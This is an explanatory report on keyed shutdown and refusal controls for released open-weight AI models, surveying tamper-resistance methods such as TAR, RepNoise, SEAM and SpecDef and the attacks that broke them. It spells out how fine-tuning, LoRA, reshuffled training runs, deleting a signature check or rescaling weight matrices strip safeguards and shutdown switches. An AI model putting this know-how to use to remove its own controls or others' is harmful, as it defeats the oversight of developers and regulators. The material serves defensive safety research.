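# Shutdown and refusal controls in released AI models that only key holders can invoke or remove

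## What a keyed control on a released model must do

A keyed control on an AI model is a shutdown switch or a refusal that only the holder of a secret key can operate. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. A developer can change or turn off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it loses that ability over other people's copies once it publishes the parameters. A keyed control is an attempt to recover a little of that ability. The key holder, perhaps the developer or a regulator, could still halt the copies or decide who gets past a restriction, and no one else could misuse or remove the control.

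### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training sets the weights by trial and error. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mistake, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers, which a fairly small program can run by doing the arithmetic.

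Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. For instance, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its radiology images. The algorithm adjusts the same numbers in the same way but runs for much less time, so fine-tuning costs far less.

Refusals come from this later training. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: showing the model examples of good answers, training it on which answers people prefer, and rewarding it according to feedback from people or from another AI. These methods give the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule written in the file. The tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, and more fine-tuning can shift it again. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for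 anyone who has the weights.

### Why nobody can call a copy back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two contrasting cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have withdrawn the file and posted a better one, but the copies already downloaded would have kept running.

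A developer who releases a model for download loses more than the ability to shut it down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after release: update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, watch for patterns of abuse, or shut the whole system down. All four require users to reach the model through a connection that the developer controls. A downloaded copy runs without that connection, so it sends the developer no logs and is updated only if its owner installs the update. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which deters casual users, but that anyone determined enough can find a saved copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional,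 because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

These worries matter because open models are capable. UK AISI found that the open models it tested in 2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. More recently, in July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and Moonshot has since published the weights. If Moonshot now trains a stricter version, it will reach only the people who choose to download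 it.

### Invoke, lift, strip

The key holder can use the key to *invoke* a keyed control (switch it on) or *lift* it (switch it off). Anyone else can try to *strip* the control, which means removing it without the key.

A shutdown control is off by default, so the model runs normally until the key holder invokes a shutdown. A refusal control is on by default. For example, the model declines detailed questions about dangerous viruses until the key holder lifts the restriction for a vetted laboratory. Both controls must withstand attempts to remove them without the key.

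Keys that lift a restriction and keys that shut a model down differ in more than the starting position, because the people running the copies want different things. A vetted laboratory wants its key to work and will make an effort to install it. The operator of a copy that a regulator is trying to halt may well want the order to fail, and has had unsupervised access to the copy since downloading it. A key that lifts a restriction can also supply something the copy lacks and needs, such as a missing piece of the model. A shutdown key has nothing comparable to add, because a running copy already has everything it needs to run. A designer can change this by making the copy need fresh permission to keep running, as proposals for chip licences do. Removed refusals are also easier to detect, since asking a forbidden question reveals them, while the removal of a shutdown switch goes unnoticed until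 someone tries to use it.

A control can be rated by its *asymmetry*, which is what the cheapest forgery or removal costs an outsider divided by what it costs the key holder to use the control. Suppose that sending a shutdown order costs a dollar. If removing the switch costs $200, the asymmetry is 200, which is poor. If removing it costs as much as training a comparable model from scratch, say $100 million, the asymmetry is 100 million. That is the practical ceiling, because at that price an attacker might as well train his own model. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defender can hope for is to make removing them difficult.

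### Keys and signatures

Cryptography is very good at one half of this. A secret key is essentially a large number that its holder keeps private. It is useful because of one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone has shown, impractical to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering the primes from their product can take longer than anyone could wait.

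The simplest keyed control would be a password. The designer runs the password through a one-way function and puts only the result into the release, so a copy can check the password without containing it. This works only once, because when the key holder types the password into somebody else's copy, the owner of that copy can read it and use it on every other copy.

A digital signature avoids the problem by using a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. Having the public key does not help anyone sign. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, let the number 4 stand for the order "stop". The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7.

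- To sign, the key holder raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. She sends out the order, 4, with the signature, 16.
- To check, anyone raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. It is 4, which matches the order.

If a prankster changes the order to 5 and reuses the old signature, the check still gives 4 and the order fails. To sign a 5 properly he needs the private 7, and working that out means splitting 33 into 3 and 11. A child can do that, so a real key replaces 33 with a number more than 600 digits long. (Real systems also boil the message down to a short fingerprint before signing it.)

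A released model must keep signing separate from checking, because anyone who downloads it can read everything in it. The same rule applies in biosecurity screening. *BioFirewall*, a screening tool, issues signed records called passports. Its test version keeps the signing key in the same running program as the screen, which gives only weak assurance, according to *BioFirewall* (2026). A proper deployment needs a separate signing service and a checker that cannot sign.

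The security of a signature scheme rests on assumptions about what mathematicians and their computers cannot do, and such assumptions sometimes fail. A bank can then move to a new scheme, but a developer who built a public key into a model cannot replace it in the copies already released.

### The part that signatures do not solve

A signature stops people without the key from forging an order, but the owner of a copy can still delete the code that checks the order.

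The check can be a step in the program that runs the model. This step reads incoming orders, verifies the signature, and halts the model if the signature is valid. The machine's owner can edit the program to remove the step, after which even a genuine order has no effect. The owner doesn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography to do this. *BioFirewall* has the same limitation. According to its documentation, nobody can forge or remove the mark on a weakly signed passport, but rejecting such a passport is "a deployer obligation", meaning it is up to whoever runs the software.

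The central difficulty with keyed controls is that an attacker who cannot feasibly forge a signature can delete the check with almost no effort. A stronger signature therefore adds almost no protection. A designer has to make the check hard to remove or ensure that a copy without the key lacks something its owner wants.

### Three adversaries

How hard a control must be to remove depends on who is trying to remove it. Zhang complains that developers are often vague about the attacker, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and time. For keyed controls, budget alone divides attackers into three groups that require quite different defences.

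**Some users weaken a model's refusals by accident.** They fine-tune the model for an ordinary purpose, and the refusals weaken with no extra effort on their part. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, reviews experiments in which training on a standard set of instructions, with no harmful examples, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The effect recurred across several families of open models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work in which only 100 harmless examples did severe damage. Wang and colleagues found in their own tests that ordinary data weakened refusals only modestly, and they point out that some of the supposedly harmless datasets contained items that a content filter flagged. The size of the effect seems to vary a lot with the data. At a minimum, a control must survive this kind of routine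 use by well-meaning people.

Some users will try to remove the safeguard by renting a few hours on GPUs, the chips that train models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model of 2023, for under $200 of computing. Developers have since built models to resist this, most famously with a method called TAR, and often report that their defences hold through thousands of training examples or more. But Casper and colleagues put the best independently tested result at several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure, but cites earlier work rather than a new test. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and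 cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down more than the computing does.

Size gives the largest open models some protection because, as Tse and colleagues observe, running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The $200 figure therefore probably does not apply to them.

One possible attacker is an organisation that can retrain the model at scale. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI took this role in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), attacking gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an adversary with expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA,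 a set of hard science questions. The budget overstates the cost of removing the refusals, which took only mild tuning, because it covered a much larger project that also tried to raise the model's skill in biology and hacking.

A control that stops the second adversary may still not keep most people from using a stripped model, because the control only has to be removed once. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified version can spread to many users, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If one of the few organisations with millions to spend strips a model and posts the result, everyone else can simply download it.

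### Where the control can sit

A designer has four places to put a keyed control, and each gives the owner of a copy something different to attack.

| Placement | What the key does | What the owner can try |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Sets off, or suppresses, a response in the weights | Fine-tune or edit the weights |
| Withheld parameters | Supplies numbers missing from the download | Rebuild or retrain the missing part |
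| Surrounding software | Satisfies a check in the program that runs the model | Delete the check |
| Hardware | Issues permission that the chip requires | Defeat the chip's protection, or use other chips |

Controls in the software around a model are the easiest to build and to remove. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable such safeguards, though it still recommends them against accidents and unskilled misuse. They are therefore worth having only against the first adversary.

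The check can also be built into the chip, which the owner cannot easily rewrite, instead of the model file. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that stop working without licences made with a private key. Such a switch disables the chip whatever model it is running, but it cannot stop a copy of the model from running on older or unlocked hardware.

If a control works by withholding parameters, attackers have no check to delete. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of weight values. The model is useless without them, and writing them back restores it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a related idea, encrypting the parameters so that only authorised users can modify the model, as promising but early-stage. A variant keeps the missing layers on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues are wary of this variant because attackers can easily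 reconstruct a small hidden portion of a model. They add that a model users cannot run in full on their own is not really open-weight.

Trained behaviour is the only one of the four that stays with every complete copy of the model, whatever chip or software runs it. It is also the one that fine-tuning attacks directly, and the results of defending it have so far been discouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) still describes existing defences as having limited robustness against attackers who adapt to them.

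## Making refusals hard to train away

If a few minutes of fine-tuning can remove a refusal, it matters little who holds the key to it. Several groups have therefore tried to choose the released weights so that training the model to give harmful answers is very slow, fails or ruins the model, depending on the method. None of these methods uses a key. They are meant to keep the control in place, which signatures don't do.

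### Choosing a bad starting point

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the ones in the data. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. A released model is valuable to an attacker because its weights are already close to weights that would serve his purpose, so fine-tuning only has to move them a short distance.

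Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, suggested releasing weights from which a harmful task is so hard to learn that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They proposed measuring success by comparing the best score an attacker can get by fine-tuning the released model on a fixed number of examples with the best he can get by training a randomly initialized network on the same number. If the first score is no higher than the second, the released model gives him no head start.

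To find such weights, they simulated the attack during training. Their program fine-tuned a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measured its performance, and then adjusted the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a worse result next time. It also kept training the original on a task the model was supposed to do well.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The researchers wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's occupation but become useless for identifying their gender. They first had to change every pronoun to "they", because otherwise even a randomly initialized network learned gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. A simulated attacker then tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the best, but did no better with the blocked model than with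 a randomly initialized one. An older technique, which scrubbed gender information from the model without rehearsing any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect. Rehearsing only 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

The experiment blocked one task on one very small model, and the designers had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the occupation test favored the method, because the blocking procedure had itself trained the model on occupations. But the central idea of judging the weights by what they become after an attack carried over to much larger models.

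### Rehearsing the attack at scale

The best-known successor is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, building one version to protect refusals and another to suppress weapons-related knowledge. Both versions start with an ordinary safeguard that fine-tuning could easily remove. TAR then repeats the following cycle, 100 times for refusals and 750 times for weapons knowledge.

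1. The program runs a simulated attack, fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps.
2. It measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy. In the refusal version, this loss is low if the copy still prefers refusing a harmful request to answering it.
3. It measures a retention loss on the unattacked model, using ordinary text. This loss rises if the model gets worse at predicting the text or if its internal activity drifts.
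4. It adjusts the unattacked model's weights to reduce both losses, throws the attacked copy away and starts again.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

**λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)**

Here θ is all the weights of the model to be released, and attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, computed on D_TR, a set of examples from the harmful domain. E is the average over attacks drawn from a prepared collection. L_retain is the retention loss, computed on D_retain, the ordinary text. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts. Tamirisa's team set them to 0.1 and 1 for refusals, and to 4 and 1 for biology, where resisting the attack therefore counts for much more.

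The retention loss has two parts of its own. For a piece of text x, it is

**L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²**

averaged over the ordinary text. L_LM is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts x. The second part compares two long lists of numbers: h_θ(x), which the model's layers produce as they process x, and h_0(x), which they produced before the cycle began. It squares the differences and adds them up.

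The formula differs from ordinary refusal training only in using attack(θ) in place of θ, but this takes much more computation. Calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights would affect the loss 64 steps later would require tracing the change through every step. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. It finds the direction that would improve the attacked copy and moves the original weights in that direction. It also gets more from each simulated attack by measuring the loss at several points, as though each were the end of a shorter attack.

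The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a good deal. In the weapons version, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the obvious choice, rewarding the model when the attacker's loss is high, produced a model whose loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell back to roughly where the attacker wanted it. They switched to rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would spread its guesses as evenly as possible over all the words it might produce next. With that loss, the simulated attacker made no progress over the full 64 steps.

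TAR made refusals only modestly harder to train away, and it made the model considerably worse at conversation. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

TAR is known mainly for its weapons version, whose scores on hazardous topics stayed near chance after most of the attacks its designers tried. TAR also lowered that version's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The first release of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests against 28 simulated adversaries.

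### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team, from Princeton and Google, tested only the weapons version of TAR, since its reported benefit for refusals was marginal. They also tested RepNoise, which is designed to protect refusals. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model until harmful questions and answers produce near-random noise in its layers, which is meant to leave fine-tuning nothing to build on. In its designers' tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

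Qi's team first re-ran the RepNoise evaluation with the original code, model and data, except that they shuffled the training examples instead of using the same order every time. Over five runs at each setting, the worst result at two of the three learning rates was about as harmful as the undefended model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so an attacker could beat the defence by repeating the training.

*Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, describes the method as very sensitive to its settings. An appendix reports that with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) the defence held for three passes through the data, while with another it failed within one pass at the same learning rate.

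TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, five times each. The paper had reported that two of them failed completely. In the re-runs, each attack succeeded at least once, raising the model's score on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, from near chance to above 60%, close to its score before TAR.

Tamirisa's team traced the problem to a fault in how a standard software library loaded the data. The library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented the examples in orders already used in the model's training. In the corrected paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, and show that the defence behaves consistently for 500 steps but erratically by 1,000.

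The original paper also made the method look stronger than it was by averaging its test results. Of the 28 adversaries in the biology tests, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset. Two used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and these largely broke the defence. The two failures barely affected the average over 28 attacks, but a real attacker would simply use LoRA.

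When TAR withstood an attack, Qi's team found that the gradients were enormous in the first few steps. The resulting updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model before the attack could make progress. When the team used settings that kept those early steps small, the attack ran smoothly and reliably succeeded. TAR's designers had chosen their loss specifically to avoid a defence that worked only at the start, but TAR seems to have been largely that kind of defence.

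Neither method had removed the information it was meant to remove. The TAR model recovered most of its hazardous knowledge after training on biology text it was never meant to forget, and RepNoise's protection largely failed after training on 100 examples with no harmful content. Unrelated data could not have restored the information if it had really been gone. Qi's team also found that the TAR model answered some harmful questions the original would have refused, and that its corrected release became oversensitive to innocent questions about biology.

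They suggest that developers follow the makers of safes, who rate a safe by the attack it has withstood. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover a burglar with an hour and better tools, and people understand that limit.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

If much of TAR's protection came from unintended early instability, a designer might try to cause a collapse on purpose. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which ties harmful training to the loss of everything else the model can do.

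SEAM makes a model get worse at ordinary work as an attacker trains it to give harmful answers. It uses two gradients. Moving the weights along the first, g_a, which is computed from harmful examples, makes the model worse at giving harmful answers. Moving them along the second, g_b, which is computed from ordinary examples, makes it worse at giving ordinary answers. An attacker moves the weights against g_a, and SEAM sets the weights so that this also moves them along g_b.

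A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, g_a, is (1, 0) and the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_b, is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. If an attacker takes a step of 0.1 against g_a, the weights change by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about (−0.1 × −0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.08.

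The full training objective has three parts:

**L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd**

L_sd is the cosine between the two gradients, and reducing it pushes them toward opposite directions. L_ul moves the model away from harmful answers in advance, so an attacker must change the model more and does more damage in the process. L_up trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals, which also kept its general abilities stable. The settings were α = 1 and β = 0.01.

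Reducing L_sd directly would require second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as every weight changes. Computing these for billions of weights is infeasible, so SEAM estimates their effect by changing the weights slightly and measuring the gradients again. Training used about 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones.

SEAM did little damage to Llama-2-7B before any attack. The model's average over four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it could still learn new ordinary tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples at increasing learning rates. At low rates it stayed mostly harmless. At the highest rate its average on the general tests fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them, and its answers to harmful questions were no longer informative. When they mixed harmful examples into ordinary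 data, as a fifth of the total, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's score rose only to 9.5% and its general abilities stayed intact.

They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that none of their main attacks met both conditions, but one attack in another test narrowly did. For that test, they built the defence using half of the harm categories in their dataset and attacked it with the other half. The gentlest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. That harmfulness score is still well below the undefended model's 27.1%, but it suggests that the defence is weaker against harms its designers did not anticipate.

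Self-destruction also hinders an attacker less than the name implies, because it ruins only his copy of the SEAM model. He loses some computing time, but he can open the original download and try a gentler attack. SEAM survived the few attacks its designers tailored to it, but they did not test very large models, and they left to future work attacks that pursue one harmful skill while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities. In later outside tests, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*) report that attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests against models with TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

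### Making every step too big or too small

None of these methods came with a proof of how much resistance it provides. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They asked what determines how many steps fine-tuning needs, and found three things a defender might change.

One way to make refusals hard to train away is to start the attacker at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes things worse even though better weights exist further away. Henderson's team thought of their method roughly this way. But such minima seem to be rare in large networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and a little randomness in training can move the weights out of it. Another way is to start the attacker far from his goal, which is difficult because the weights of a well-trained model are already close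 to good weights for almost any task. The remaining option is to use the curvature of the loss.

Curvature limits the learning rate. For a single weight x with a loss of ½Lx², the curvature is L and the gradient is Lx, so a step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηL)x. With L = 1 and η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then to 0.81, and continues toward the minimum at zero. With L = 10,000 and the same learning rate, it jumps to −999 and then to 998,001. To avoid this, η has to stay below 2/L, which is 0.0002 here.

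With one weight, small steps would be fine, because a steep valley gets the weight to the bottom quickly anyway. But a model has billions of weights, and in the simplest kind of training they share one learning rate. If the loss is steep in even one direction, the attacker has to take steps small enough for that direction, so he barely moves in the others. At a learning rate of 0.0002, he needs about 3,500 steps to get halfway to the bottom in a direction with a curvature of 1. Better training methods take fewer steps, but for a large class of them, the best possible guarantee on the number of steps still grows with the square root of the curvature in the steepest direction.

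Many language models also learn nothing at learning rates below about one in a million, because the changes to their weights are too small to have any numerical effect. If a defender can raise the curvature until training is unstable even at the lowest useful rate, no learning rate will work.

A method called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, does this. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of weights), which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on a network's steepest curvature that grows with the largest singular value of one of its matrices. Increasing that singular value therefore raises the curvature, provided that the neighbouring parts of the network line up with it reasonably well.

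On its own this change would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds an extra layer that cancels it. Suppose a layer is a single weight of 2, followed by an extra layer with a weight of 1. An input of 3 comes out as 6. Now multiply the first weight by 10,000 and divide the second by 10,000. The output is 3 × 20,000 × 0.0001, which is still 6. But training is now harder to control, because a small change to the second weight has a much larger effect. Raising that weight by 0.001 would have changed the original output by 0.006, but it changes the altered version's output by 60.

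In most experiments, SpecDef inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Scores on general tests moved by no more than about one percentage point, even with a multiplier of one billion. The procedure runs once, before release, and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI.

The researchers then fine-tuned protected models on harmful answers, running each attack three times. Each entry below gives the average number of steps until the model either reached a harmfulness score of 60% or collapsed, followed by its average harmfulness at that point. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

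| Model and learning rate | No SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, lowest tested | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some runs collapsed | 13 steps, 62%, some runs collapsed | 10 steps, 4%, all collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, highest tested | 40 steps, 75% | 10 steps, 25%, some runs collapsed | 10 steps, 16%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 3%, all collapsed |
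| GPT-OSS-20B, lowest tested | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%, some runs collapsed | 10 steps, 26%, all collapsed | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B, highest tested | 193 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 26%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 0%, all collapsed | – |

Every attack in the table fails if the multiplier is large enough. On Llama this took a multiplier of one million, because some attacks at the lowest learning rate still worked at 10,000. On GPT-OSS-20B, 10,000 was enough to make every run collapse. The researchers also tried attacks using training methods designed to cope with steep losses. These failed too, though stopping the best of them in every run took a multiplier of 100,000. In separate tests of recovering deleted biology knowledge, all ten earlier defences failed once the researchers varied the learning rate.

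The column for a multiplier of 1,000 shows that SpecDef can speed up an attack if the multiplier is too small. At the lowest learning rate, the attack on Llama took 33 steps instead of 293, and the attack on GPT-OSS-20B took 16 instead of 580. Some of those runs count as collapsed, but the average harmfulness was slightly higher than without the defence. Inflated singular values make the gradients larger, which speeds up the attack unless the steps are large enough to disrupt training. A developer who chose a small multiplier to be safe could therefore release a model that is over 30 times quicker to corrupt than an undefended one. The multiplier needed to disrupt training differs between models, so developers have to find it by testing each one.

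### What undoing it costs

The paper's other main result is a limit on the defence. If the defender has inflated the largest singular value to M, a skilled attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M for any whole number k, but the model becomes roughly k times larger. For example, if M is 10,000 and k is 4, the value falls to 10.

The defender has to multiply the value many times over to make the attacker's model only a few times larger. Suppose that fine-tuning works normally once the value is down to 10. The attacker then needs a model about four times larger if the defender sets the value to 10,000, and about eight times larger if the defender sets it to 100 million. Each extra zero adds one more multiple of the original model's size, however large the value already is. To force a hundredfold increase, the defender would need a value with a hundred zeros, but the number format that most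 AI software uses stops at around 38 zeros.

Rosati and colleagues measured the resources needed to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten training steps. Applying SpecDef to every layer more than doubled the model's size. Restoring normal training then took a further fourfold increase in size with a multiplier of 100,000, and a tenfold increase with a multiplier of 10 million. In the tenfold case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That is only a nuisance on a model this small, but a tenfold increase on a model with hundreds of billions of weights could put the attack out of reach of somebody renting a few GPUs for an afternoon. Nobody seems to have tried it at that scale.

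The theorem gives a level of effort at which an attacker can always succeed, but an easier attack may exist. The researchers think this is unlikely for the general approach. They concede that SpecDef as published is not secure against someone who recognises it, because they did not try to disguise the change. They saw no point in doing so, since the general attack would work anyway.

The formal result covers changes that slow a model's training by raising the curvature while leaving its answers the same. A companion theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about how networks are built, the only way to do this without limit is to inflate the weight matrices. The paper argues more broadly that any method that protects a model only by making harmful training take longer faces the same attack. TAR seems to fall under that argument. SEAM is harder to place because it protects a model partly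 by delaying harmful training and partly by making that training damage the model.

The theorem does not rule out defences that don't depend on the speed of training. Rosati's team mention three: hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running; functional encryption, which lets a key holder compute only certain permitted results from encrypted data; and model compilation, which turns the model into a program whose parts are hard to access. They have not shown that any of these would work for a large language model. Two of the three again rely on something that only an authorised party has.

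### Accidents and adversaries

Some of the methods help when fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident, as might happen when a hospital trains a model on its own records. This is much easier to prevent than deliberate removal. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model and a SEAM model on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. Afterwards the ordinary model correctly refused 90% of unsafe requests, down from 100%, and the SEAM model refused 98%. The weapons version of TAR also stayed mostly resistant after harmless training. When trained on economics, it gained five points on economics questions and only two on hazardous biology. But its designers warn that the model may perform poorly if a user's training data happens to include some of the blocked material.

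RepNoise does worse, because 100 harmless examples were enough to undo it. However, earlier researchers had picked or written those examples because they erode refusals, and a typical user might not come across them. SpecDef prevents accidents crudely, by blocking all further training. The hospital could not weaken the model's refusals, but it also could not teach the model to read its scans. That suits a model that people will only run as it is, but one of the main reasons to download a model's weights is to adapt it. Rosati's team hope that a later version could block some kinds of training and allow others.

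A determined attacker with a few hundred dollars may go through several failed training runs against TAR, or ruin a few copies of a model protected by SEAM. SpecDef might stop him if the model is very large and he doesn't understand how it was changed. Rosati's team say that even a high training cost would deter only people with little skill or money, and would not prevent a state from removing the safeguards. These defences would hardly hinder an organisation with a budget in the millions, like the one OpenAI imagined when it attacked its own model.

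The attacker's job is also easier than it looks, because the model already has the knowledge he wants about viruses or explosives. He only has to get it to stop refusing, and Kuo and colleagues show that he may not need to train it at all.

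## Removing the capability instead of refusing

Refusal training changes whether a model will answer a question but leaves its knowledge of the answer mostly intact, so that knowledge is still there if someone removes the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has.

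If a model had never learned hazardous biology, an attacker who removed its refusals would get answers, but they would be wrong. To get correct ones, he would need material on the subject and enough training for the model to learn it. A developer can try to keep this knowledge out of a model through unlearning, which tries to remove it from a finished model, or data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training begins. Unlearning can be applied to any existing model and needs only a short extra round of training. Filtering has to be planned in advance, because adding it later means training the model again from scratch.

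Both approaches work on knowledge, but neither seems to work well on attitudes. O'Brien's team tested models that other researchers had trained on data cleaned of toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply, from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can find. Removal therefore suits restrictions on dangerous knowledge, but it cannot provide a shutdown switch, which is a behaviour the designer wants to add.

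### Unlearning with RMU

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as steering a model's internal activity on hazardous text toward a random vector while preserving its activity on other text. RMU comes from the group that created WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and is the unlearning method researchers most often use as a baseline when measuring tamper resistance.

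As a model reads, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU picks one layer and adjusts the weights that lead up to it so as to reduce

**‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²**

averaged over many texts. Here x_f is a piece of hazardous text and x_r a piece of ordinary text. As in TAR's retention loss, h_θ(x) and h_0(x) are the lists produced with the current and the original weights, here by the chosen layer alone. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much it matters to leave ordinary text alone.

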